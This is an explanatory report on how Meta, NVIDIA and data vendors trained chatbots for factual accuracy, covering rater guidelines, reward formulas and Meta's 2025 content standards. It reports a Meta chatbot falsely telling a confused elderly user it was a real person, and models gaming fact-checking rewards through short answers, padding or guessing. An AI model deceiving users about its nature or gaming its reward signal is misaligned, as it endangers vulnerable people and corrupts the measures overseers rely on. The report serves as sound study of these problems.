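Touvron and colleagues also asked the model the same factual questions 25 times at various levels of randomness. Training on comparisons made its answers to each question more alike, but that doesn't show they became more truthful, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

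### How Llama 3 learned to decline questions

Meta still used human comparisons for Llama 3 but handled factual accuracy differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes raters choosing between answers from two models, again with four strengths of preference. Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. It also discarded pairs whose answers were too similar.

Raters now also improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The reward model learned to rank the edited answer first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last. If both answers contained a wrong date, a rater who noticed the mistake could correct the better answer instead of just approving it.

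To make Llama 3 more factual, Meta relied mainly on the model itself. Its researchers wanted the model to "know what it knows", so they tested it on passages from its own training text:

1. Take a passage from the text.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Collect several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as a reference.
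5. Have it judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have it write a refusal to train on.

Suppose a passage gives 1931 as the year a small town's bridge opened. If Llama 3 keeps giving other years when asked, Meta trains it to decline to answer, but it can go on answering if it keeps giving 1931.

This method gets closer to honesty than a rater can, because repeated questions give some evidence of whether the model knows a fact or is guessing. It is weaker on factual accuracy, because the passage may be wrong. If the bridge opened in 1932, a model that says so would learn to refuse.

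Because Meta knew its training text was not always correct, it collected a "limited set of labeled factuality data" on sensitive topics where false or contradictory claims are common. Raters may have made these labels, but the paper does not explain who did or what instructions they followed.

Raters had a larger role in teaching Llama 3 to use tools, including web search and a service for mathematical and scientific questions. They compared or edited the model's messages one at a time, so they could correct the model when it misread a search result, but they could not rate or edit the result itself.

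Meta also filtered its training examples automatically. Llama 3 rated general English examples for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and Meta counted those with top marks as high quality. It also counted examples whose reward model scores were in the top quarter. The two methods often gave different results, and Meta kept any example that either one selected. An example that Llama 3 had marked down for inaccuracy could therefore stay in the training data if it scored highly on the reward model, which was trained on raters' preferences.

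### Checking claims without raters

A later research project at Meta removed raters from fact-checking. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues write in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that people are too slow and expensive to check long answers. They also found that two models trained to reason step by step had rates of false claims that were, on average, 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of similar models without that training.

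Their system splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. They cut the average time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, which made the system fast enough to use during training. A Llama model wrote the 7,000 training questions, based on examples from real users and an existing set of factual questions.

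Rewarding only the share of supported claims backfired. The model learned to write short answers, since it is easier to get one fact right than 50. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded detail, it could go off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version said that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

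*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that the evidence supports. The last term rewards relevance and overall quality through *w*, which is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count.

The choice of λ determines when guessing raises the expected reward. Suppose an answer has ten claims, nine of them supported, and adding another would not affect *w*. If λ is 0, adding the claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than an 82% chance of being supported. The threshold falls to about 73% if λ is 0.1 and to about 38% if λ is 1. These weights are only illustrations, but they show that an automatic checker can also encourage guessing if its designers value detail too highly.

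The formula treats all errors alike, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong film date. Google, by contrast, had told Bard's raters to treat some errors as minor. The checker also depends on what a web search finds, so, like LaMDA's instructions, it can go wrong when many websites repeat a mistake.

On six sets of questions, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. Chen and colleagues measured this with the original, slower version of the checker, partly to show that the model had not just learned to exploit the fast one. But the two versions work similarly, so errors common to both could have inflated the score. Having people check a sample would have provided stronger evidence.

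### Physicians and Scale AI

Meta has continued to invest in human judgement. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in the data vendor Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026, to "curate training data that enables more factual and comprehensive responses", in Meta's words as reprinted by ARY News. This is a clear change from Llama 2, whose selection tests did not require medical knowledge. Physicians are much more likely to notice that a normal blood test doesn't rule out cancer. But "curate" could mean writing answers, correcting them or choosing among existing ones.

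Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions, and beat its rivals at the time. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes this partly to the physicians' data. Meta had also improved the model's design and later stages of training, so we can't tell from the score how much the physicians contributed. In October Meta released a more capable series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) promotes mainly for carrying out personal and professional tasks as an agent.

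## Meta's 2025 content standards and false statements

Meta asked the people who wrote answers for Llama 2 to be truthful. Two years later, in August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that permitted chatbots to make some false statements. The document is more than 200 pages long and covers the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It defines which chatbot behaviours Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training these products, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries Reuters' main report.

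Meta confirmed the document was authentic. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Reuters quoted and summarised passages but did not print the whole text. Other articles on the story, such as Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), rely on its reporting. Reuters also did not specify what the contractors did with the standards, so they may have written answers, compared them or only flagged violations.

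Wilkins, in *Mark Zuckerberg Has No Problem With People Using His AI*, describes how Meta sorted example answers into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" columns. In an example on race and intelligence, the two answers were nearly identical, but the unacceptable one also contained a dehumanising insult. A contractor would learn from this pair to look for insults, but not whether the rest of the answer described the evidence fairly.

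### False statements with a label

Meta let its chatbots create false content as long as they explicitly acknowledged it was untrue. One example was an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family has chlamydia. Meta called the claim "verifiably false" and would have allowed the article with a disclaimer.

Such an article is factually inaccurate, but the label makes it more honest because readers who see the label know not to believe the claim. The rule also allows legitimate requests, such as a teacher's request for a fake news story for a class to analyze. However, the label protects only the people who see it, and a user can copy the article without the disclaimer.

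The rule also works only if someone knows the claim is false. Meta identified the claim as false in its own example. A contractor judging an article about a less famous person would have to check the claim, and one who assumed it was true would see no need for a label.

A separate rule barred Meta AI from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice with language such as "I recommend". Meta had a similar concern about "unqualified advice" in Llama 2, when an answer could lose marks for lacking a disclaimer. Both rules govern how a chatbot presents advice, so it can follow them and still get the facts wrong.

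### The quartz-crystal answer

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a companion story Reuters published the same week, quotes the standards on medical information. They allowed a chatbot to say that advanced (Stage 4) colon cancer is usually treated by "poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". The document described this as "obviously incorrect information" but permitted it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

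The quoted answer has no label, so it seems to conflict with the rule about false content. The label rule may have covered only falsehoods that users request, with no rule for a chatbot's own mistakes. Alternatively, Meta may have counted the general warning at the start of its chats as an acknowledgement. The first explanation seems more likely, since Meta justified the answer in the document by citing the lack of an accuracy requirement, not the warning.

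A general warning is much weaker than a label on a particular claim, because it applies equally to every message and doesn't help the reader tell true ones from false ones. It is also easy to miss. Horwitz's story is about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had had a stroke and was having bouts of confusion. His chat with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" opened with a notice that some messages might be "inaccurate or inappropriate", but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen.

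Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied "I'm REAL" and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Horwitz found no restriction in the standards on chatbots telling users that they are real people. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, written three years earlier, barred it from pretending to have a body or a human life history. Meta's standards may not have caused Billie's reply, but a contractor applying them would have had no rule for rejecting Billie's claim to be real.

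### A floor and a target

Meta wrote that its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. They were therefore a floor, which separates violations from permitted answers, rather than a target, which describes what makes one permitted answer better than another. Because the standards permitted the quartz-crystal answer, contractors were not supposed to report it as a violation. This did not mean that Meta wanted its chatbots to give that answer, and Reuters did not report that any of them had.

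Meta's later work with physicians on Muse Spark is an example of a target, which was to make health responses more accurate and thorough, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That target favours the more accurate of two answers but doesn't make the other a violation.

In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls documents like Meta's some of the best documentation of how these systems "can be expected to behave", and wants AI companies to be more open about such decisions. But minimum standards show only what a company will tolerate. To predict how a chatbot usually answers, an outsider would also need to know what answers the company wants.

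Suppose a user asks how doctors usually treat Stage 4 colon cancer. The table shows how two people might judge three answers. One person applies only the rules Reuters described, and the other ranks the answers by how accurate and useful they are.

| Answer | Using only the floor | Using a target |
|---|---|---|
| "Usually with chemotherapy, sometimes combined with targeted drugs or surgery." | Acceptable | Best |
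| "I recommend chemotherapy." | Unacceptable, because it is definitive healthcare advice | Second |
| "By poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals." | Acceptable | Worst |

The first person followed the rules but passed a false answer and rejected a more accurate one. A model trained only on these decisions would not learn to prefer the chemotherapy answer in the first row to the one about quartz crystals.

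Most developers want both kinds of judgement, so the effect on truth depends on how they combine them. A simple method is to start with a score for quality and subtract a penalty for violations:

$$R = h - Kv$$

Here *h* is the quality score, *v* is 1 if the answer breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *K* is the size of the penalty. If the three answers in the table have quality scores of 2, 1 and −3, and the penalty is 5, their final scores are 2, −4 and −3.

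The best answer still scores highest, five points above the quartz-crystal answer. Neither breaks a rule, so the gap comes entirely from the quality score. Leaving accuracy out of the floor does no harm here, provided the target rewards it. But the quartz-crystal answer now scores one point higher than "I recommend chemotherapy", because the penalty for that answer's wording is larger than the difference in quality.

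The danger is greater if the developer replaces the target with the floor on sensitive subjects. Without the quality score, the best answer and the quartz-crystal answer both score 0. Meta did something similar with Llama 2, using the safety score instead of the helpfulness score for prompts it tagged as risky. It has not disclosed whether it still trained its models this way in 2025, or whether its safety raters used the standards.

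The same problem arises when a developer evaluates a finished model. If Meta counted only violations of these rules, a chatbot that gave every patient the quartz-crystal answer would have no recorded violations.

The quartz crystal answer is also unusually easy for a preference rater to judge, since almost anyone would prefer an answer that recommended chemotherapy. An answer that recommended an outdated combination of drugs would meet the minimum standard too, and it might win the comparison if the rater had no medical training.

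### Should accuracy be part of the floor?

Meta had practical reasons not to treat every false statement as a violation. Doing so would put a wrong film date in the same category as content that sexualises children, and because all chatbots make mistakes, a count of violations would reveal little about either problem. Contractors would also have to research every answer, which Bard's raters said they had no time to do. Fiction, satire and one-sided essays would need exemptions.

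These are good arguments against requiring all information to be accurate, but much weaker ones against a narrow rule on dangerous falsehoods. Nobody needs research to reject the quartz-crystal answer, which Meta called obviously incorrect. Google has had such rules. Its safety objectives for LaMDA ruled out content that contradicts well-established expert consensus, and its safety policies for Gemini bar medical advice that does so.

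Meta also has narrow rules about misinformation in users' posts. It lists the kinds it acts against, and accounts that repeatedly share them can lose reach, lose advertising rights or be removed. According to a blog post from Loyola University Chicago, Meta removes misinformation that poses a risk of physical harm and promotions of miracle cures. Meta might therefore have removed a user's post promoting quartz crystals as a cancer treatment while permitting its own chatbot to say that crystals are the usual treatment for cancer.

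A person who asks a chatbot about cancer treatment may need that treatment, and Meta is the source of the answer. Both points weigh against the difference, though one could defend it on the grounds that a post can reach thousands of people and a chatbot's answer usually reaches one. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that producing troubling content is "clearly a different question" from letting a user post it, morally, ethically and technically, but that the legal position was still unsettled.

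It is harder to show that Meta's standards made its models less truthful. Wilkins points to a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2025, in which researchers asked chatbots to write medical misinformation in an authoritative, scientific tone. Meta's Llama complied every time, claiming, for example, that vaccines cause autism. Wilkins attributes this to training decisions like those in the document. However, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok also complied every time, and their developers weren't using Meta's standards. Anthropic's Claude refused more than half of the requests, so training can evidently make a difference. The study also tested whether chatbots would produce falsehoods on request, not how often they misinform people who ask sincere questions.

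### What Meta removed and what it left

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta was still revising the document but had not changed the other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to provide the updated version and had no comment on the example about the British royal.

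As of mid-August 2025, Meta had disowned the passages about children, but Horwitz reports that it had not changed the provisions allowing chatbots to give false information, such as the one about quartz crystals.

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the document "does not accurately reflect our policies" (Miller, 2025, *Hawley opens probe into Meta after reports of AI romantic exchanges*). The spokesperson said that hundreds of examples, notes and annotations were "separate from the policies" and reflected teams grappling with hypothetical scenarios.

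This could explain the quartz-crystal passage. An employee who had to classify an absurd answer might have searched the policies, found no rule against it and written a note saying so. If the note was wrong, Meta could have corrected it by citing a policy that required accuracy, but it cited none in its published replies to Reuters and Fox News.

The distinction between policies and examples also matters less to a contractor than to the company. General rules rarely settle unusual cases, so a contractor is likely to look for the most similar example and rate the case the same way. If that example conflicts with the policy, the contractor's ratings will too.

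### Inquiries and revisions since August 2025

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the day after Reuters' report. It mainly concerned harm to children, but Hawley (2025) also demanded documents that bear on accuracy. These included every draft and version of the standards, the company's guidelines for evaluators, safety reviews that mentioned medical advice, and its statements to regulators and the public about limits on such advice. The evaluator guidelines could be the most informative, because they might show what raters were told to aim for, if anything, beyond the minimum set by the standards.

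Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to The Financial Express' *US senator Hawley launches probe into Meta AI policies*. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, reported in its blog post *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* that Meta later handed over some material but missed the deadline for full compliance.

On 19 August, ten senators, including Hawley, raised misinformation more directly in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025). They wrote that Meta's practices "allow for the proliferation of misinformation" and that it was unclear whether the revisions covered false content for children. They asked what Meta had changed in 2025 and requested its updated policies, but none of their 11 questions was about whether chatbots had to give accurate information.

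In September, Markey (2025) asked how Meta had produced the standards, how it added and approved examples, and how it used the document in developing its chatbots. Full answers would test the claim that the examples were separate from the policies. They could also show whether contractors used the standards only to catch violations or also to choose between answers.

The publicly known revisions concerned the protection of young people. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that in late August 2025 Meta announced "interim changes" to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. Business Insider then obtained revised guidelines that contractors were reportedly using. These still divided content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and the changes described in Engadget's *Meta has introduced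 revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* concern child sexual abuse and romantic roleplay involving minors. Business Insider published only an excerpt, so Meta may have kept, rewritten or deleted the quartz-crystal passage. In July 2026 Meta added alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*).

State officials came closer to addressing accuracy. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to demand more quality control over their chatbots, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General, concerns "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and links them to harms including poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis. Meeting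 this demand would require companies to prevent some false answers, since a chatbot that endorses a user's delusion gives false information. But it would not necessarily prevent ordinary mistakes, such as an error about a cancer drug, because these need not be sycophantic or delusional.

Hawley's subcommittee was still investigating Meta in July 2026. By then, the subcommittee's stated concerns were Meta's dealings with China, its knowledge of harms to children, and whether its executives had misled Congress (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026).

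## Instructions used by data vendors: NVIDIA's HelpSteer guidelines and vendors' own documents

NVIDIA has published almost all of its instructions to the contract raters who worked on its HelpSteer datasets, while Google and Meta have not published the full instructions for the people who rate Gemini or Llama. Each HelpSteer dataset contains answers from language models and the scores that raters gave them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) print one version of the guidelines in *HelpSteer2*, leaving out only some of the worked examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a longer version from 2025.

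NVIDIA wrote the HelpSteer guidelines, and data vendors supplied the raters. Scale AI recruited about 1,000 people in the United States for the 2024 dataset. In 2025, Scale AI handled general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated handled 13 languages other than English. Together they used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI has also worked for Google and Meta, but its raters may have followed different rules on those projects.

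### Questions that raters had to skip

In 2024, raters had to flag and skip a task if it contained personal information, required fluency in another language, required coding ability, or asked about the AI assistant itself. NVIDIA added several flags in 2025, and any one of them ended the task. These three affect what raters could record about truth:

- The question needs information from after July 2024.
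- The model would need something it may not have, such as internet access or today's date.
- The user wants medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

The first two spare raters from judging answers to questions the models had no way of answering correctly. The third removes many of the questions on which a false answer could do the most harm. A question about the right dose of Lisinopril, which Google used as an example for Bard's raters, would probably be removed. Raters then don't have to guess whether the dose is correct, but a reward model trained on the data won't learn from those questions what good dosage advice looks like.

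The coding flag resembles the skip rule that Google dropped for GlobalLogic's raters in December 2024. NVIDIA kept its version and collected a separate set of coding tasks from people with software engineering experience. Its science raters needed a relevant degree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters in an earlier project with Scale AI also skipped tasks they could not rate effectively. Because of those skips, and because raters sometimes considered neither answer in a pair valid, some samples had fewer than three usable ratings, though these made up less than 10% of the total.

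### How NVIDIA defined correctness

Raters scored each answer on five axes: correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The 2024 guidelines also included a pass-or-fail safety rating. NVIDIA defined a correct answer as one "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" that also covers everything the user asked for. It used a scale from 0 to 4 in 2024 and from 1 to 5 in 2025, with nearly the same descriptions.

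| 2024 score | 2025 score | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Nothing false, misleading or invented | No necessary detail missing |
| 3 | 4 | Mostly accurate, with nothing misleading or invented | A small amount missing |
| 2 | 3 | A mix of correct and incorrect, possibly with minor inventions | Some details may be missing |
| 1 | 2 | Mostly wrong, possibly with several false statements | Mostly incomplete |
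| 0 | 1 | Everything wrong or invented | Task not attempted, or the wrong task |

Read literally, these descriptions penalise a small error more than a small omission, because an answer that leaves something out can still get the second-highest score, but one with a single invented detail can't. This is stricter than the Michael Jackson example in Google's instructions for Bard, which treated a wrong film date as minor. It is also much clearer than Meta's review criteria for Llama 2, which did not mention accuracy.

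Raters also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as "contains incorrect information", which a developer could use to separate false answers from incomplete ones. The 2024 guidelines define the box for false premises in two ways. In one list it is for an answer that fails to address a false premise, and in another it is for an instruction that contains one. If a user asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the model explains that it isn't, a rater would leave the box empty under the first definition but tick it under the second. A developer who treated every tick as a fault would then penalise a correct answer.

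In 2025 NVIDIA settled on the first meaning but moved the box to the coherence axis. It told raters to use the box only when the omission made the answer confusing or misleading.

The 2024 guidelines include a scored example in which a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer, which blames eczema on a tainted body and soul, gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence and 1 for helpfulness. The other, a long list of treatments that breaks off mid-word, gets 3 for correctness. By NVIDIA's definition, an answer with that score contains nothing misleading. But the list recommends Benadryl cream, and dermatologists generally advise against antihistamine creams for eczema because they can cause allergic rashes. Raters without medical training would be unlikely to question that recommendation, especially after seeing it in an approved example.

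### Rules about uncertainty

Several of NVIDIA's rules concern honesty, but only the kind a rater can judge from an answer's wording. For questions that required internet access, the 2024 guidelines ranked an answer that declined for that reason above one that made up facts.

The 2025 guidelines apply a similar idea to old information. For example, Spain won its fourth men's European football championship in July 2024, so an answer that it has won three times is out of date and loses marks for correctness. But NVIDIA told raters not to deduct marks if the answer said Spain had won three times "as of July 2021", though they still ticked a box to record that it was outdated. The rule rewards answers that date their information, and raters can apply it without knowing what the model "believes".

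In 2024, NVIDIA also asked raters whether they were very confident, somewhat confident, or not confident in their correctness score. The last option was for cases where they couldn't verify key information. A developer could give those scores less weight, much as Google could have used the notes that Gemini's raters added on topics outside their expertise. The correctness section of the 2025 guidelines doesn't include this question.

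### One answer through the five axes

Suppose a user asks, "How was penicillin discovered?" and a model replies, "In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria would not grow near a mould that had contaminated one of his dishes." A second version leaves out the year, a third changes it to 1938, and a fourth credits Louis Pasteur instead of Fleming. A rater who checks the facts might give these scores on the 2024 scale.

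| Axis | Correct answer | No year | "1938" | "Louis Pasteur" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Combined score | 7.75 | 6.30 | 5.50 | 3.40 |

The errors don't affect coherence, complexity or verbosity. NVIDIA's guidelines note that even an incorrect answer can be succinct.

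The last row uses weights from one of NVIDIA's reward models. NVIDIA trained the model to predict the raters' score on each axis, and the loss was the squared difference between prediction and rating. For a test called RewardBench, NVIDIA then combined the five predictions into a single number:

$$S = 0.65\,h + 0.8\,c + 0.45\,k + 0.55\,x - 0.4\,v$$

Here *h* is helpfulness, *c* correctness, *k* coherence, *x* complexity and *v* verbosity. NVIDIA chose the weights that gave the best test results and gave correctness the largest. In this example, the wrong year lowers the score by 2.25 points and the wrong discoverer lowers it by 4.35.

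Even so, the scores can reward guessing. A response that omits the year scores 6.30, while one that includes it scores 7.75 if the year is right and 5.50 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score when the year has more than a 36% chance of being right. If the rater misses half of the wrong years, guessing always raises the expected score, because a wrong year then averages 6.63. A different rater might not mark down the missing year, which would make guessing less attractive.

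### Checking facts and explaining scores

The 2025 guidelines allowed raters to check facts with a public search engine, using sources that weren't behind a paywall. The guidelines use the word "may", but the paper describes raters as "encouraged" to do so. LaMDA's raters, by contrast, had to search before they could call a reply correct. The paywall rule excluded many medical and scientific journals, so a rater with a chemistry degree might have had to rely on a free summary instead of the original study.

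Raters had to explain each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and each choice between answers in 10 to 50 words. These explanations make it harder to click through tasks without reading them, and they give a reviewer something to check, such as a claim that "the response gives the wrong year". But NVIDIA told raters not to include the links they had used for fact-checking, so a reviewer who doubted that claim would have to look up the year again.

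NVIDIA also banned phrases such as "I think that" from the explanations. This probably made the text more uniform and easier to train on, but it removed the most natural way for raters to express doubt.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA counted how many explanations contained words related to correctness, such as "accurate", "wrong" or "missing". It found them in 49.4% of explanations overall and 62.4% of those for science questions. Some of the words are about completeness, so the share that discussed factual errors was probably smaller.

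Training on the explanations did not help much. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write the rater's reasons before naming the better answer. It chose correctly on 88.1% of RewardBench's tasks, compared with 90.0% for a version that only named the better answer and 94.1% for their best model, which learned from the scores. The explanations may still help people audit the data.

Raters were not allowed to copy text from ChatGPT or other AI systems. If they did, the dataset would record a chatbot's opinion as a person's, including any errors the chatbot couldn't recognise. Cox reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that the data vendor Mercor's contracts also prohibit the use of language models.

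NVIDIA's paper describes a broader ban than the guidelines do, covering any use of language models. A rater who asks ChatGPT when Fleming made his discovery, then writes the explanation without help, has broken the ban in the paper but perhaps not the rule in the guidelines. A rater could also see AI-written text without looking for it, since Google had shown AI Overviews above some US search results since May 2024.

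### Choosing between two answers

In 2025, raters scored both answers and then chose the better one. NVIDIA told them to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy.

This order could favour a false answer. Suppose a user asks for three facts about penicillin. The first answer gives three, one with a wrong date, and the second gives two, both true. A rater who applies the order strictly would prefer the first answer, though one who has already lowered its helpfulness score because of the wrong date might choose the second.

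NVIDIA also told raters to weigh the overall effect of errors instead of counting them. Its example is the question "Who won the Euro 2024?" Spain beat England in Berlin on 14 July. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first because the user asked who won.

Google used similar reasoning in the Michael Jackson example, but NVIDIA's raters also scored correctness separately and could tick the box for incorrect information. Their ratings therefore still reflect the errors in the date and city, even though they preferred the answer. A developer who trains only on the choices would lose that information.

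Raters could not call two answers equally good. If they saw no difference, NVIDIA told them to slightly prefer the shorter one, which counteracts the habit of favoring longer answers. They could reject both answers only when the errors were so serious that choosing the better one was pointless. The rating "much better" was appropriate when one answer was entirely correct and the other had a major mistake.

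The strength of a choice matters in training. NVIDIA's version of the reward-model loss multiplies the usual formula by *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L = -m \log \sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

A rater who confidently prefers a false answer can therefore do three times as much damage as one who slightly prefers it.

The vendors' raters differed in how strongly they expressed their choices. Raters at Scale AI most often clearly favoured one answer, while ratings from Translated clustered around a tie. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual questions may also have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

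### Agreement and what filtering removed

NVIDIA measured how well raters agreed using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between raters}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Wang and colleagues report three stages for the 2024 dataset.

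| Axis | At first | After clearer rules and vendor checks | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Raters agreed on correctness about as well as on helpfulness, and better than on any other attribute. Part of the improvement in agreement came from discussions with Scale AI about difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. At least two people at Scale AI also reviewed each rating. The rest of the improvement came from removing ratings that disagreed. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

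Three people first rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. For example, two raters might miss that an answer wrongly credits Pasteur with discovering penicillin and give it 4 for helpfulness, while a third catches the error and gives it 1. If both extra raters also miss the error, NVIDIA keeps three scores of 4 and drops the only correct rating. If both catch it, NVIDIA keeps the three low scores and drops the two mistaken ones.

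Scale AI also removed people who consistently disagreed with others. Many were probably careless, but a specialist who often noticed errors that others missed could disagree just as often.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter process produced better data overall. For the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters worked through Scale AI, and one person scored each answer. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on that dataset scored 66.1% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the 2024 data scored 88.8%. The prompts and answers also changed between the two datasets, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the extra raters and the filtering. RewardBench also mostly tests things other than factual accuracy, such as recognising working code.

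Wang and colleagues report that filtering raised agreement on the choices between answers even more, from 0.489 to 0.878. They dropped pairs whose raters disagreed widely and also excluded from training the 22% of samples that averaged to a tie. Some of those ties could be pairs in which one rater noticed a subtle error and the others didn't. If so, the reward model was trained on fewer of the examples that would have helped it detect such errors.

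In the 2025 dataset, agreement after filtering was between 0.894 and 0.897 for Scale AI's three groups of questions and 0.857 for Translated's. These figures also measure only agreement among the remaining raters. NVIDIA could have tested accuracy by having independent experts score a sample of answers and comparing their scores with the raters'.

### How closely correctness follows helpfulness

In the 2024 data, the correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness was 0.943 (1 is a perfect correlation), up from 0.853 in the original *HelpSteer*. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, at 0.060.

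Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more once models write well. The average coherence score had reached 3.64 out of 4, so most answers were about equally readable and differed in quality largely because of their content. This suggests that raters weren't simply impressed by length.

But the correlation doesn't show that raters valued truth so highly. The correctness axis includes completeness, so an answer that ignores half the question loses marks on both axes even if it contains no falsehoods. The same person also gave both scores, so a rater who liked an answer and missed its errors would mark it high on both.

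The close match also limits what a separate correctness score can add, because such a score helps only if raters score correctness differently from helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five scores. Separating accuracy from completeness might help, because raters would then have to look for false statements as a separate task.

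### From raters to an AI judge

NVIDIA also used the 2025 data to train a model that writes an analysis of each answer and then scores it. The raters had several pages on judging correctness, including rules for old information and false premises. The model's instructions reduce this to whether the response is "accurate and complete", plus a mention of hallucinations under creativity, so the model has to learn the rest from the raters' scores.

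During training, the model lost one point for each point of difference between its scores and the raters'. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 and the preference from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first answer is much better and 6 means the second is. Suppose the first answer is false and the second is true, but raters scored them 5 and 4 and slightly preferred the first, which is a 3 on the preference scale. A model that caught the error might score the answers 2 and 5 and the preference 6. It would lose 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points, while a model that gave the same scores as the raters would lose none.

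### Mercor's sample instructions

Mercor publishes sample instructions that its clients can adapt. Because they are templates, they can't be tied to a particular model, and a client may have changed every line. They still give some idea of what a vendor considers normal.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* tell raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. OpenAI had also put helpfulness above truthfulness when its raters labelled training data for InstructGPT. Mercor defines an accurate answer as one that "contains accurate information, doesn't mislead the user, and includes all relevant information". This combines factual accuracy, part of honesty, and completeness, so a low score could mean that an answer is false or just that it is too short, as in NVIDIA's guidelines.

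Raters must also explain any trade-offs. In Mercor's example, answer A is more accurate but somewhat harmful, and answer B is less accurate but less harmful. A rater who prefers A should mention this trade-off. Without the explanation, the client couldn't tell whether the rater had considered the harm or missed it. The explanation would be even more useful when a rater picks the less accurate answer, since the client could see that the rater had noticed the error and chosen the answer for another reason.

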